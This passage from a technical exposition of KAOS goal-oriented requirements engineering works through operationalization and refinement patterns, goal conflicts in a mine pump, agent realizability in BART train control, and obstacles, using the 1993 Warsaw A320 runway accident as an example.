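The names are the same as for an AND-refinement, but the definition differs in two ways. First, it omits Dom. Suppose the pump had a mechanical interlock that holds the switch on for as long as the flag is on. With that fact in Dom, the trigger alone would guarantee the goal. The analyst cannot use that fact under this definition, because Letier and van Lamsweerde hold that an agent may not rely on domain properties to realize its goal. Van Lamsweerde's later account is less strict in practice, because his formula for a bounded search for counterexamples includes Dom. With the interlock,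 the search would accept the trigger-only controller, although the definition rejects it.

The second difference is that minimality in a refinement only rules out superfluous subgoals, while in an operationalization it requires the goal to entail the conditions, so they cannot be stronger than the goal. Banning SwitchPumpOff altogether would still give a complete and consistent operationalization, but the ban is not entailed, since the goal allows the controller to stop the pump once the flag is off.

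Completeness and minimality together make the conditions equivalent to the goal. The pump's conditions also pass this test. If FlagOn ⇒ ○SwitchOn is true, the switch turns on after every position where the flag is on and the switch is off, which satisfies the trigger. The switch can turn off only after a position where the flag is off, which satisfies the precondition.

### Everything not forbidden can happen

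The history with the flickering switch contains a change from on to off that no condition required. Such a history could not arise in a specification language with what Letier and van Lamsweerde call a *generative semantics*, where nothing changes unless an operation in the specification changes it. Statecharts, a notation for state machines, works this way. If the model contains only SwitchPumpOn, nothing in it can turn the pump off, and an analyst can prove that the trigger alone guarantees the goal.

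The proof holds only until someone adds the operation SwitchPumpOff for another purpose, such as saving electricity. The old goal may then fail, so the analyst has to recheck it and every other goal the new operation might affect. KAOS therefore uses a *pruning semantics*, in which every change is possible unless a condition forbids it, so adding to the model doesn't break goals that already held.

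Under a pruning semantics, the analyst would have to write down everything that an operation leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Two built-in rules, called frame axioms, make most of these statements unnecessary.

The first axiom is that an operation changes only the variables listed as its output. SwitchPumpOn has the pump switch as its only output, so it cannot silence the methane alarm. The alarm can change in the same step only if another operation changes it. The model has to allow simultaneous operations because a trigger requires the controller to act immediately. If two triggers become true in the same state, the controller has to act on both in one step.

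The second axiom is that any change matching an operation's domain conditions counts as an application of that operation. The proof above relies on this axiom to treat the change from on to off as an application of SwitchPumpOff. If a colleague later adds an operation called EmergencyStop that also turns the switch off, every emergency stop is also an application of SwitchPumpOff, so the controller may perform it only when the flag is not on. The water goal is still guaranteed, but in some emergencies people might want to stop the pump even when the flag is on.

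### Reusing the derivation

The pump proof never depended on pumps or water. Letier and van Lamsweerde turn it into a pattern for any goal of the form C ⇒ ○T, which they call *Immediate Achieve*:

| Operation | Before | After | Required condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op1 | ¬T | T | Trigger: C |
| Op2 | T | ¬T | Precondition: ¬C |

An analyst who substitutes FlagOn for C and SwitchOn for T gets the two pump operations without repeating the proof. Van Lamsweerde applies the same pattern to the rule that a railway signal must not show "go" one step after any moment when a train is on its block of track. The result is a trigger for setting the signal to "stop" when the block is occupied and a precondition that allows setting it to "go" only when the block is empty.

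The methane alarm needs a different pattern because its goal has a deadline:

MethaneCritical ⇒ ◊≤d AlarmOn

MethaneCritical means that the measured methane is at or above the critical level. The *Bounded Achieve* pattern uses only one operation, RaiseAlarm, whose trigger becomes true when the methane was critical d − 1 time units ago and the alarm has been off from then until now. With d = 3 and critical methane at step 5, the controller may leave the alarm off at steps 5, 6 and 7. The trigger becomes true at step 7, and the alarm sounds at step 8, the last step that meets the deadline. The trigger uses d − 1 instead of d because the operation takes one step.

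The goal needs no second operation because it only requires the alarm to go on by the deadline, not to stay on. Miners would probably also want a Maintain goal to keep it on.

The trigger also leaves the controller free to act earlier. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes an eager controller, which performs an operation as soon as its preconditions permit, from a lazy one, which waits until a trigger forces it. Both satisfy the alarm goal, so developers must choose between them before implementing the specification. RaiseAlarm has no required precondition, so an eager controller would sound the alarm even in clean air. An eager controller therefore makes sense only if another goal is added to prevent false alarms.

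Patterns can also reveal gaps. Letier and van Lamsweerde expect a first draft of the pump's operations to contain only the trigger, and matching the draft against Immediate Achieve exposes the missing precondition. They also worked from an operation back to a goal, using the description of an autopilot. It stated that a certain mode engages if the pilot dials in an altitude more than 1,200 feet above the current one and presses a button. They used the pattern to turn that statement into an explicit goal, so that an analyst can ask WHY about it.

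It is less certain how many real goals fit the patterns. Letier and van Lamsweerde cite a survey in which 92% of 555 published property specifications matched a small set of forms, but their own experience with operationalization patterns came mostly from case studies in the literature. *Learning Operational Requirements from Goal Models* (2009), which also uses the mine pump as a case study, describes an alternative in which a tool suggests the operational requirements, and the engineer elaborates scenarios and selects among the suggestions.

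### When water and methane rise together

So far the pump's operations serve only the water goal and ignore the rule that the pump must not run when there is too much methane. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, put the two goals side by side. In the notation used above, they are

HighWater ⇒ ○MotorOn

MethaneCritical ⇒ ○¬MotorOn

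The goals are consistent, because a history in which the water never gets high satisfies both. They remain consistent after adding ◊HighWater to guard against guarantees that hold vacuously, because the water may be high while the air is clean. The goals become incompatible only when both dangers occur at the same moment.

Van Lamsweerde calls goals G₁ to Gₙ *divergent* if there is a boundary condition B that meets three requirements:

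1. Dom, B and all the goals together entail false.
2. Dom, B and all but one of the goals do not entail false, whichever goal is left out.
3. The environment of the responsible agents can behave in a way that makes B true.

(If there is only one goal, a condition of this kind is an obstacle to it.)

One can derive B by assuming that one goal fails and working backwards through the other. The methane goal fails if, at some point, the methane is critical and the motor is on one step later:

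◊(MethaneCritical ∧ ○MotorOn)

According to the water goal, high water is enough to make ○MotorOn true. Replacing ○MotorOn with HighWater gives

B = ◊(MethaneCritical ∧ HighWater)

If B is true, the motor must be both on and off at the next step, which is impossible. The controller can leave the motor off if the water goal is removed, or turn it on if the methane goal is removed, so each goal alone is compatible with B. Nothing in the mine prevents water and methane from rising together, so the third requirement holds too.

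In the mine, the conflict follows directly from the two goals. Other conflicts depend on domain properties that are easy to overlook. Van Lamsweerde's example is a scientific journal with two goals: authors never learn who reviewed their paper, and they receive each review exactly as the reviewer wrote it. Working backwards through facts about what can reveal a person's identity, he derives a boundary condition in which the reviewer is French and the only well-known French expert on the paper's subject. Her typical mistakes in English then identify her. The journal could avoid asking her, or it could weaken the second goal so that an editor may correct her English.

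### The same conflict among the operations

The conflict also appears in the operations, where it takes the form of contradictory instructions. The controller's share of the methane goal is

MethaneCritical ⇒ ○¬SwitchOn

(The motor must now also stop when the switch is off, an assumption that the water goal did not need.) Applying Immediate Achieve to this goal gives each operation a second required condition:

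| Operation | DomPre | Trigger | Required precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwitchPumpOn | Switch off | FlagOn, for the water goal | ¬MethaneCritical, for the methane goal |
| SwitchPumpOff | Switch on | MethaneCritical, for the methane goal | ¬FlagOn, for the water goal |

KAOS has a consistency rule for operations:

ReqTrig ∧ DomPre ⇒ ReqPre

Whenever an agent must perform an operation, it must also have permission to perform it. If an operation has several required conditions, all of its preconditions must hold whenever any of its triggers holds.

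For SwitchPumpOn, the rule becomes

FlagOn ∧ ¬SwitchOn ⇒ ¬MethaneCritical

which fails if the flag is on, the switch is off and the methane is critical. The controller must turn the pump on and may not do so. If the switch is already on, SwitchPumpOff breaks the rule in the same way. Whatever the position of the switch, the controller has no correct next step.

A plain consistency test would miss this, because many histories satisfy all four required conditions. But the conditions exclude every history in which the flag is on while the methane is critical, and the controller cannot keep gas out of the mine.

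Van Lamsweerde's own OpenDoors example breaks the rule if trains can stop anywhere other than at platforms. When a train halts in a tunnel, the controller must open the doors because the trigger "has just stopped" is true, but it is not permitted to because the precondition "is at a platform" is false. Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend resolving such contradictions at the level of the goals, which cause them.

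### Ways out

The simplest resolution is to weaken one of the goals. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, report two resolutions that Letier and others had worked out by hand. One weakens the water goal:

HighWater ∧ ¬MethaneCritical ⇒ ○MotorOn

The other weakens the methane goal:

MethaneCritical ∧ ¬HighWater ⇒ ○¬MotorOn

Weakening either goal removes the contradiction, but the results for the miners are very different. With the weaker water goal, the pump stays off until the methane clears and the mine may flood in the meantime, so Avoid[MineOverflowed] is no longer guaranteed. The miners' survival then depends on the alarm getting them out before the water harms them. With the weaker methane goal, the pump runs in air that may explode. Weakening the water goal is clearly the better choice if the alarm works, though the formulas don't show this.

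Choosing the weaker water goal also makes both operations satisfy the consistency rule. The trigger on SwitchPumpOn becomes FlagOn ∧ ¬MethaneCritical, and the required precondition on SwitchPumpOff becomes ¬FlagOn ∨ MethaneCritical.

Van Lamsweerde makes the same kind of choice for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. For safety, the commanded speed of an accelerating train may exceed its actual speed only by a margin that depends on the distance to the next obstacle. For passengers' comfort, the commanded speed must exceed the actual speed by more than 7 mph. The goals conflict when the safe margin is 7 mph or less. He keeps the safety goal and makes this case an exception to the comfort goal.

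An analyst who does not want to weaken either goal has other options. Van Lamsweerde's list is general, and the mine examples here are only illustrations:

- Avoid the boundary condition. Better ventilation might prevent methane from becoming critical while the water is high.
- Restore the goals afterwards. The mine accepts a temporary violation, and the pump starts again once the air is safe.
- Anticipate the conflict. The controller empties the sump early when methane begins to rise.
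- Separate the objects. The methane goal could cover only electric pumps, with a pump that cannot ignite gas as a backup.

All four cost something, whether in equipment or in risk. They also create new goals, which need refinement and may conflict with others.

### Finding conflicts by machine

An analyst can compare two pump goals by eye, but a large goal model contains too many combinations to check this way. The KAOS work on conflicts goes back to *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998). The paper's conflict patterns work only for goals written in certain forms, so later researchers looked for more general methods.

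Degiovanni and colleagues use a *tableau*, a finite graph that represents every way of satisfying a set of temporal formulas. Their program builds the tableau for the goals and deletes the contradictory parts. Anything outside the remaining states violates the goals, so its description is a candidate boundary condition. For the pump, the program produces

◊((¬HighWater ∧ MethaneCritical ∧ MotorOn) ∨ (HighWater ∧ (MethaneCritical ∨ ¬MotorOn)))

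Degiovanni and colleagues present this as an improvement on ◊(HighWater ∧ MethaneCritical) because it covers more situations. But one of those situations is high water in clean air with the motor off, which happens each time the water reaches the mark and the pump is about to start. Both goals can hold in such a history, so the formula as printed is not a boundary condition for goals with a one-step delay. If MotorOn is read as the motor's state one step later, that problem disappears, but the formula becomes equivalent to "at some point, at least one of the two goals fails", the trivial answer their definition is meant to exclude.

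The definition itself is partly responsible. In place of van Lamsweerde's third requirement, about what the environment can do, it requires only that B not be the negation of all the goals together. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) lists another formula that qualifies for the pump:

(HighWater ∧ ○¬MotorOn) ∨ ◊(MethaneCritical ∧ ○MotorOn)

This means that the water goal fails immediately or the methane goal fails at some time, so an engineer can't learn from it why they might fail together. A formula of this shape would make almost any two unrelated goals "divergent", as long as each can fail without the other. Van Lamsweerde's third requirement would rule out such a pair, since no behaviour of the environment could force a failure if the agents can satisfy both goals. In *Unavoidable Boundary Conditions*, Uchitel, Cirelli and Alrajeh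 take a control perspective on goal conflicts, which the simpler definition lacks.

The number of boundary conditions returned is also a practical problem. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) replaced the tableau with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. Carvalho and colleagues ran it on 25 specifications from the literature, and it returned between 2 and 38 boundary conditions for each. It returned 14 for the mine pump, even though that specification has only one domain property and two goals, which conflict in only one kind of situation.

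Carvalho and colleagues then tried to automate the resolutions. Their program, ACoRe, changes the goals by replacing operators or parts of formulas, and searches for versions that are consistent with Dom and compatible with the boundary conditions. It favors versions close to the original in both their text and the histories they permit. It found at least one resolution for every specification with either of two genetic algorithms. On average, each search method left the engineer no more than about eight resolutions to compare per specification.

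Carvalho and colleagues had human-written repairs for eight of the specifications. The genetic algorithms found an equivalent or more general repair in three of these cases, and an unguided search did so in two. Every method succeeded on the mine pump, so it is probably too easy a case to distinguish them. Since the searches missed most of the human-written repairs, an engineer cannot count on finding the intended one in the program's list, though the other suggestions are not necessarily bad.

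ACoRe can generate both handwritten resolutions for the pump. Each adds one short exception to one goal, so they are equally distant from the original text, even though one could flood the mine and the other could cause an explosion.

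## Refinement patterns and assignment to agents in the BART train control system

A railway needs many more controllers and formulas than a mine pump, which has one controller and needs only a few formulas, so proving each refinement from scratch would take a long time. The refinement patterns of Darimont and van Lamsweerde let an analyst reuse proofs, and the tactics of Letier and van Lamsweerde help the analyst find an agent that can take responsibility for a goal. A train control system planned for BART shows how the patterns and tactics work together.

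### The BART case

BART began developing its Advanced Automatic Train Control system (AATC) with Hughes Aircraft and Morrison Knudsen early in 1994, starting from a military radio system. According to Railway Gazette, BART ultimately wanted to run trains two minutes apart in the Transbay Tubes, its crossing under the bay, so that it would not need extra tunnels. In a press release on the project's $19.5 million in federal funding, BART promised nearly double the number of passengers. Harrar (1999), in *BART's AATC Program Will Revolutionize Train Control*, describes trains running faster, closer together and more smoothly, controlled by radios on board and along the track. Computers beside the track would locate the trains and send them commands.

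Requirements researchers know the system through a public document by Berg, Winter and Ringland (2001), *Bay Area Rapid Transit District Advance Automated Train Control System Case Study*, which informally describes the part of AATC that controls speed and acceleration. Van Lamsweerde chose this case study for his 2001 survey because it concerned a real, safety-critical system and came from people involved in the development, who had no stake in his method. The system may never have carried passengers. The Signal Identification Wiki's *BART Advanced Automated Train Control (AATC)*, a weak source, reports that General Electric halted development after taking over the company then responsible for it.

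Van Lamsweerde's goal graph for BART has service goals, such as serving more passengers with faster trains at shorter distances, and safety goals that limit how far the railway can go in that direction. One safety goal concerns speed on each segment of track:

On(tr, s) ⇒ tr.Speed ≤ s.SpeedLimit

A train that straddles two segments is on both, so it must keep to the lower speed limit. A train must therefore slow down before it enters a slower segment.

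Another safety goal keeps trains apart. If tr1 follows tr2, then

Following(tr1, tr2) ⇒ tr2.Loc − tr1.Loc > tr1.WCS-Dist

where WCS-Dist is the distance that the following train needs to stop in the worst case, given its present speed. (Van Lamsweerde's survey prints the subtraction the other way round, which works only if positions count down in the direction of travel.) The formula treats trains as points, so a fuller version would also subtract the length of the train in front.

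### Proving a refinement once

Darimont and van Lamsweerde proposed proving a refinement once for placeholders and then substituting real conditions for them, as with the operationalization patterns for the pump. Three patterns for an Achieve goal C ⇒ ◊T illustrate this. In them, M is an intermediate condition that the analyst chooses.

| Pattern | Subgoals that together guarantee C ⇒ ◊T |
|---|---|
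| Milestone | C ⇒ ◊M<br>M ⇒ ◊T |
| Cases | C ∧ M₁ ⇒ ◊T<br>C ∧ M₂ ⇒ ◊T<br>C ⇒ M₁ ∨ M₂ |
| Guard introduction | C ∧ M ⇒ ◊T<br>C ⇒ ◊M<br>C ⇒ C W T |

Names vary here too. Van Lamsweerde's survey calls the guard pattern "decomposition-by-case", although it has only one case and a condition to wait for.

Each proof starts from an arbitrary position i at which C is true and has to find T at i or later.

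*Milestone.* The subgoal C ⇒ ◊M implies that M is true at some position j ≥ i. The other subgoal then implies that T is true at some position k ≥ j. Since k ≥ i, ◊T is true at i.

In the *cases* pattern, at least one of M₁ and M₂ is true at i, because C ⇒ M₁ ∨ M₂. The subgoal for a true case then gives ◊T at i. The proof requires C ⇒ M₁ ∨ M₂ whether or not it is a domain property. It often is one, as with "a copy is available or it is not" in the library example.

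*Guard introduction.* If C W T holds from i onwards, either T eventually becomes true, as the parent requires, or C stays true forever. In the second case, C still holds at the position j where M becomes true, so C ∧ M ⇒ ◊T gives T at j or later.

Van Lamsweerde describes a library of refinement patterns for Achieve, Maintain and Avoid goals. An analyst checks a refinement by finding the pattern it matches, without doing temporal logic.

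Substituting conditions into a pattern preserves only the guarantee that the subgoals entail the parent goal, so the analyst must still check consistency and minimality for each use. If the analyst replaces M with T in the milestone pattern, the second subgoal becomes T ⇒ ◊T, which is always true and so superfluous. If M can never hold, the first subgoal forbids C from ever happening, and the parent goal holds vacuously, as in the mine example that ruled out high water.

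### The train that left too early

Van Lamsweerde shows the value of a pattern on a simpler railway, where the track consists of numbered blocks and a signal guards each one. The goal TrainProgress requires a train on one block to reach the next:

On(tr, b) ⇒ ◊On(tr, b+1)

A first draft of the refinement has two subgoals. SignalSetToGo requires the signal to turn to go eventually, and ProgressWhenGoSignal requires a train with a go signal to advance:

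On(tr, b) ⇒ ◊Go[b+1]

On(tr, b) ∧ Go[b+1] ⇒ ◊On(tr, b+1)

The draft sounds complete, but here is a history that defeats it:

| Step | Train | Signal for block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on block 1 | stop |
| 1 | on a siding | stop |
| 2 onwards | on a siding | go |

The train is on block 1 at step 0 and the signal turns to go at step 2, so SignalSetToGo is true. ProgressWhenGoSignal is also true, because the train is never on block 1 while the signal shows go. But the train never reaches block 2, which violates the parent goal.

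An analyst who compares the draft with the guard pattern would see the gap without searching for a history. With On(tr, b) for C, On(tr, b+1) for T and Go[b+1] for M, the draft contains two of the pattern's three subgoals. The missing one is TrainWaiting:

On(tr, b) ⇒ On(tr, b) W On(tr, b+1)

It requires the train to stay on its block unless it reaches the next one, which excludes the siding.

The analyst still has to choose the right pattern. The guard pattern is better here because it separates setting the signal from keeping the train in place, duties that belong to different agents. A milestone refinement would also work if the milestone were "the train is on the block and the signal shows go", but the subgoal of reaching that milestone would combine the two duties.

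The name TrainWaiting also promises more than its formula delivers. A train that runs past a stop signal onto the next block satisfies it, since the formula only bars the train from going anywhere else. Preventing that requires a safety goal, and adding one exposes a further problem. If the signal shows go for one step and then returns to stop before the train has moved, ProgressWhenGoSignal still obliges the train to advance at some point. Should the signal then stay at stop, the train cannot obey both goals. The railway can avoid this conflict by keeping the signal at go until the train has passed:

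On(tr, b) ∧ Go[b+1] ⇒ Go[b+1] W On(tr, b+1)

The guard pattern could not have revealed this, because the three subgoals do guarantee TrainProgress.

Patterns helped with the BART document itself in a similar way. The document contained the goal that no train enter a closed gate, and by asking WHY, van Lamsweerde found the goal that no train be on a switch in the wrong position. Matching the two goals to a pattern produced a second subgoal, that the gate be closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position. This subgoal is needed because a train that never enters a closed gate could still pass through an open one onto a switch in the wrong position.

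### Adding up deadlines

TrainProgress has no deadline, so no finite record can refute it. Suppose the signal must turn to go within three minutes and a train with a go signal must advance within two. The milestone and guard patterns then both give the sum:

On(tr, b) ⇒ ◊≤5min On(tr, b+1)

The milestone proof hardly changes, because the two waits follow one another. The guard proof needs more care, because it must now show that T becomes true by the deadline, not just at some point. Let j be the position, at most three minutes after i, at which the signal shows go. If the train is still on its block at j, it advances within two more minutes. If it is no longer there, TrainWaiting implies that it reached the next block by j, within the first three minutes. In the case pattern, the parent's deadline is the longer of the two cases' deadlines rather than their sum, because only one case has to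 be completed.

An analyst who copies the parent's five-minute deadline into both subgoals therefore guarantees the parent goal only within ten minutes. Over twenty moves from block to block, each with a five-minute limit, the guarantee for the journey is 100 minutes, though most trains may take far less. A tighter guarantee requires a separate goal for the whole journey, because the block limits allow every move to take the full five minutes.

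### The patterns in Event-B

Event-B is a formal method in which a model consists of variables and events. Each event has a condition under which it can occur and an effect on the variables. Developers begin with an abstract model and add detail step by step, proving that each new model is faithful to the previous one. This resembles goal refinement, but Event-B developments normally begin with a specification of what the system does, after the reasons for doing it have been discussed.

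To close this gap, *An Event-B formalization of KAOS goal refinement patterns* expresses the goal model itself in Event-B and builds it up incrementally, guided by the refinement patterns. Earlier combinations of the two methods generated an Event-B specification from a KAOS model. With the new approach, developers could use Event-B and its industrial tools all the way from goals to program. In *From Goal-Oriented Requirements to Event-B Specifications*, Aziz and colleagues see the methods as complementary for a similar reason: goals help to identify the key properties, and Event-B helps to design a more operational system.

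Event-B's standard proofs mostly show that events preserve certain properties and do nothing the more abstract model forbids. A railway on which no train ever moves could satisfy such properties but would violate TrainProgress. An "eventually" goal therefore needs a further proof that the relevant events take place.

### What an agent can realize

Analysts can use patterns to check that subgoals are sufficient, but not to decide when to stop refining. For that, Letier and van Lamsweerde define when a goal is *realizable* by an agent.

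An agent *monitors* some variables and *controls* others. Many agents can monitor a variable, but at most one can control it. At each step, the agent chooses the next values of its controlled variables based on the values of its monitored and controlled variables so far. A goal is realizable by the agent if some rule for making these choices produces all the histories that the goal allows and no others. This excludes the pump controller that satisfies its goal by never turning the switch off, because it produces only some of the allowed histories. The rule only has to exist, and an agent with several goals will usually have to follow a stricter rule.

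Checking every possible rule would be infeasible, so Letier and van Lamsweerde prove an equivalent test. A goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five causes applies. The railway examples here, apart from the level crossing, are illustrations.

| Cause | Example | Some tactics |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot monitor a variable in the goal | A controller on board must keep its distance from a train it cannot see | Introduce an image of the variable and a goal that the image be accurate |
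| The agent cannot control a variable that the goal constrains | A computer beside the track must slow a train whose brakes it cannot operate | Introduce a command and a goal that another agent carry it out |
| The goal refers to the future | A level crossing must open its gate when no train will be in the crossing for the next d time units | Anticipate the event, weaken the goal, or replace the current state by the previous one |
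| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | A train must reach the next block within five minutes, but a broken-down train may be standing there | Prevent the condition, or weaken the goal to exclude it |
| The goal has no deadline | A train must eventually reach the next block | Add a deadline, or replace "eventually" by "next" |

The theorem covers the causes but not the tactics for removing them. Letier and van Lamsweerde collected these tactics from examples in the literature and from industrial case studies, and they expect the list to grow. Each tactic comes with a refinement pattern they have already proved, so applying it removes a cause and keeps the refinement correct. For the first two causes, the list also includes splitting the goal by a milestone or by cases, so that different agents can handle the parts.

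The level crossing shows why a tactic may change how the system is required to behave. A controller cannot determine whether a train will arrive, but it can determine that no train is close enough to arrive within d time units at top speed. If it opens the gate only when this condition holds, a slow train nearby keeps the gate closed even when the original goal required it to be open. Drivers wait longer, and the analyst has to weaken the goal to allow this.

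### Keeping trains apart

None of the obvious candidate agents can realize the stopping-distance goal. The trackside computer can neither detect where the trains are nor operate their brakes. The onboard controller can operate its own train's brakes but cannot detect the train in front.

Van Lamsweerde refines the goal into three subgoals:

- the speed and acceleration that the control system commands are safe
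- the train responds safely to the command
- the preceding train does not stop suddenly

Introducing a command deals with the lack of control. The computer must issue a safe command, and the on-board controller must carry it out.

The goal of keeping a worst-case stopping distance between trains needs the subgoal about sudden stops, even though that distance exists in case the train in front stops suddenly. In an invented example, a train travels at 20 metres per second, 250 metres behind another. In the worst case its brakes take hold after two seconds and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 40 metres plus 200 metres to stop. The train in front derails and stops dead. One second later the gap is 230 metres, but the following train is still at full speed and its worst-case stopping distance is still 240 metres. This violates the goal, although the train comes to rest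 10 metres short of the wreck. The stopping-distance goal is therefore stronger than its parent goal of avoiding collisions, and needs an assumption that the parent does not need in this case.

The computer still has to choose a command without seeing the trains. Letier and van Lamsweerde's tactic for this is to introduce a *tracking object*, a record inside the software that stands for something outside it. In the BART model, each train tr has a record ti of type TrainInfo. The tactic replaces a goal about trains by three others:

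- each train has exactly one record, and the link between them never changes
- the record is accurate, so that ti.Loc = tr.Loc and ti.Speed = tr.Speed
- the command is safe according to the records

Van Lamsweerde names the last one SafeCmdMsg. Whenever the computer sends a message cm to a train with record ti1, and that train follows one with record ti2, the goal requires

cm.Accel ≤ F(ti1, ti2) ∧ cm.Speed > G(ti1)

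The acceleration commanded in the message must not exceed F, a function of both records, and the commanded speed must exceed G, a function of the train's own record. The formula also determines the interface. The control system must monitor the records and control the acceleration and speed in the message, and the on-board controller must monitor those two values. Read strictly, the formula still requires an instant reaction to the current records. Using the previous step's records instead removes this requirement.

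The leaf goals are assigned to agents as the BART document suggests. The tracking system is responsible for accurate estimates, the speed and acceleration control system for safe commands, and the on-board controller for a safe response. If the project builds only the control software, the goals assigned to the tracking system and the on-board controller are assumptions.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

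The accuracy goal requires equality, which no radio system can deliver. *A Survey* (De Groot, Hooman and colleagues, 2001), which covers formal methods for the BART case, lists uncertain positions and noise among the features that make the case interesting. Letier and van Lamsweerde allow accuracy goals to include tolerances and delays, and the resulting penalty is easy to calculate.

Suppose every recorded position is wrong by at most e metres and is at most a seconds old. The following train may be e metres further ahead than its record shows, and may have travelled another v × a metres since, where v is its maximum speed. The train in front may be e metres further back than its record shows. If it does not roll backwards, its movement since then can only have widened the gap. Therefore

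real gap ≥ recorded gap − 2e − v × a

With errors of up to 5 metres, records up to half a second old and a top speed of 30 metres per second, the computer must keep the trains 25 metres further apart than their stopping distance requires. It must also calculate the stopping distance from the highest speed that the following train could have reached by now. AATC was supposed to bring trains closer together, so poor accuracy would leave BART with less capacity.

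Without an accuracy goal, the model would not include the 25 metres. If a specification treated the recorded positions as the real ones, checking the software against it would not reveal the mistake. Letier and van Lamsweerde blame neglected accuracy goals for many serious accidents that people attribute to poor requirements.

They also report that the tactics helped them build fairly large goal graphs "significantly faster than before", but give no measurements. For BART and for London's ambulance service, they often changed the order in which they applied the tactics, and reached the same requirements through different intermediate goals. The tactics still required knowledge of railways, since somebody had to think of a command as the link between computer and train. The formulas the patterns produced also often needed adjusting by hand.

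### Who calculates the safe acceleration

BART's document puts the calculation beside the track. Van Lamsweerde's survey sketches an alternative in which each train calculates its own acceleration. The two designs are an OR-refinement of the stopping-distance goal, because their subgoals differ:

| | Central design | Distributed design |
|---|---|---|
| Information that must reach the following train | A safe command | The speed and position of the train in front |
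| Agent that calculates the safe acceleration | The control system beside the track | The controller on board |
| Assumption about the train in front | It does not stop suddenly | It does not stop suddenly |

An analyst can also keep the subgoals and change only the agent, which van Lamsweerde calls agent substitution. For instance, he considers giving the goal of commanding safe accelerations to another computer, the vital station computer, in case the control system commands an unsafe one. In his later account, he compares different boundaries between the software and its environment by assigning a goal to different agents. Moving a goal from a driver to a program, for example, turns an assumption into a requirement.

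The distributed design removes the danger that a command arrives late, but information about the train in front can now be late. This seems less serious. In the calculation above, the term v × a came entirely from the age of the following train's own record. If that train can measure its own position on board without delay, the term disappears and the extra distance falls from 25 metres to 10. An old position for the train in front errs on the safe side, again provided that train never rolls backwards. However, every train must carry a computer that the railway trusts to do the calculation, and a central system with information about the whole line may be better at keeping traffic moving.

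Both designs assign every leaf goal to an agent that can plausibly realize it, so realizability is not a basis for choosing between them. Van Lamsweerde suggests comparing them by their contributions to soft goals such as lower costs and more passengers. In 2001 he still called the selection of alternatives "by and large an open problem", and Letier and van Lamsweerde's tactics generate alternatives but don't rank them.

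## Defining and deriving obstacles, shown on a runway landing

A jet that has just landed slows down partly by reverse thrust, in which its engines push air forwards. The pilots need it while the aircraft is rolling along the runway, which gives the goal

MovingOnRunway ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The software must also prevent reverse thrust in flight, where it can cause a crash, so it needs some sign that the aircraft has landed. Turning wheels are an obvious one. Van Lamsweerde and Letier refine the goal into two subgoals:

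MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The subgoal about the wheels is an assumption about the aircraft and the runway, and the subgoal about reverse thrust is a requirement on the software. The refinement meets all three conditions for an AND-refinement, but the assumption can be false, because an aircraft can slide along a wet runway without its wheels turning.

### The landing in Warsaw

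The runway example comes from Michael Jackson's 1995 book *Software Requirements & Specifications* and is based on a real accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit. They banked right against the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched the runway nine seconds before the left ones.

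| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main wheels touch down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew move the reverser levers to full |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main wheels touch down, and the reversers unlock |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

For five seconds the crew demanded reverse thrust without getting it, and they could not override the lock. The aircraft covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns. At its average deceleration, it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop, so earlier braking might have been enough. The investigators still named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the aircraft's design as a limit on what the crew could do.

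Jackson's version, as van Lamsweerde and Letier present it, differs from the aircraft's real logic. The A320 had these conditions:

| Device | When the aircraft allowed it to work |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed |
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) | Both shock absorbers are compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turn faster than 72 knots |
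| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs exceed a separate, computed speed |

(The report is inconsistent about the brakes, because its account of the landing ties them to the 72 knots as well.)

Reverse thrust therefore did not depend on turning wheels at all. The refinement that failed in Warsaw relied on a different assumption:

MovingOnRunway ⇒ BothStrutsCompressed

For nine seconds this assumption was false and the reversers stayed locked, as the software's specification required. Jackson's simplified version contains the same form of mistake but with a different physical cause.

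### What counts as an obstacle

An *obstacle* is a condition that can occur and that makes a goal fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier credit the idea to Colin Potts, who introduced it in *Using Schematic Scenarios to Understand User Needs* (1995). Potts looked for obstacles informally, by exploring scenarios in which people interact with software. Van Lamsweerde and Letier added a formal definition. A statement O is an obstacle to a goal G if it meets two conditions:

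1. Obstruction: O, Dom ⊨ ¬G
2. Domain-consistency: O, Dom ⊭ false

An analyst can establish domain-consistency by describing a history that satisfies both O and Dom, as with the library that passes Ann over forever.

Since ⇒ includes an "always", the negation of a goal written with it begins with "eventually". For the assumption about the wheels, the negation is

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

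Van Lamsweerde and Letier use an alarm to show why obstruction alone is not enough. A device must raise the alarm if its pressure is too low while it is running:

Running ∧ PressureTooLow ⇒ AlarmRaised

Suppose somebody proposes an obstacle with two parts. The alarm stays silent whenever the pressure is too low during startup, and at some point the device is running and starting up with low pressure. If both parts are true, the goal fails. But Dom contains the fact

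Running ⇒ ¬Startup

so the proposed situation cannot occur, and any protection against it would be wasted. Without the consistency condition, every impossible statement would vacuously count as an obstacle to every goal.

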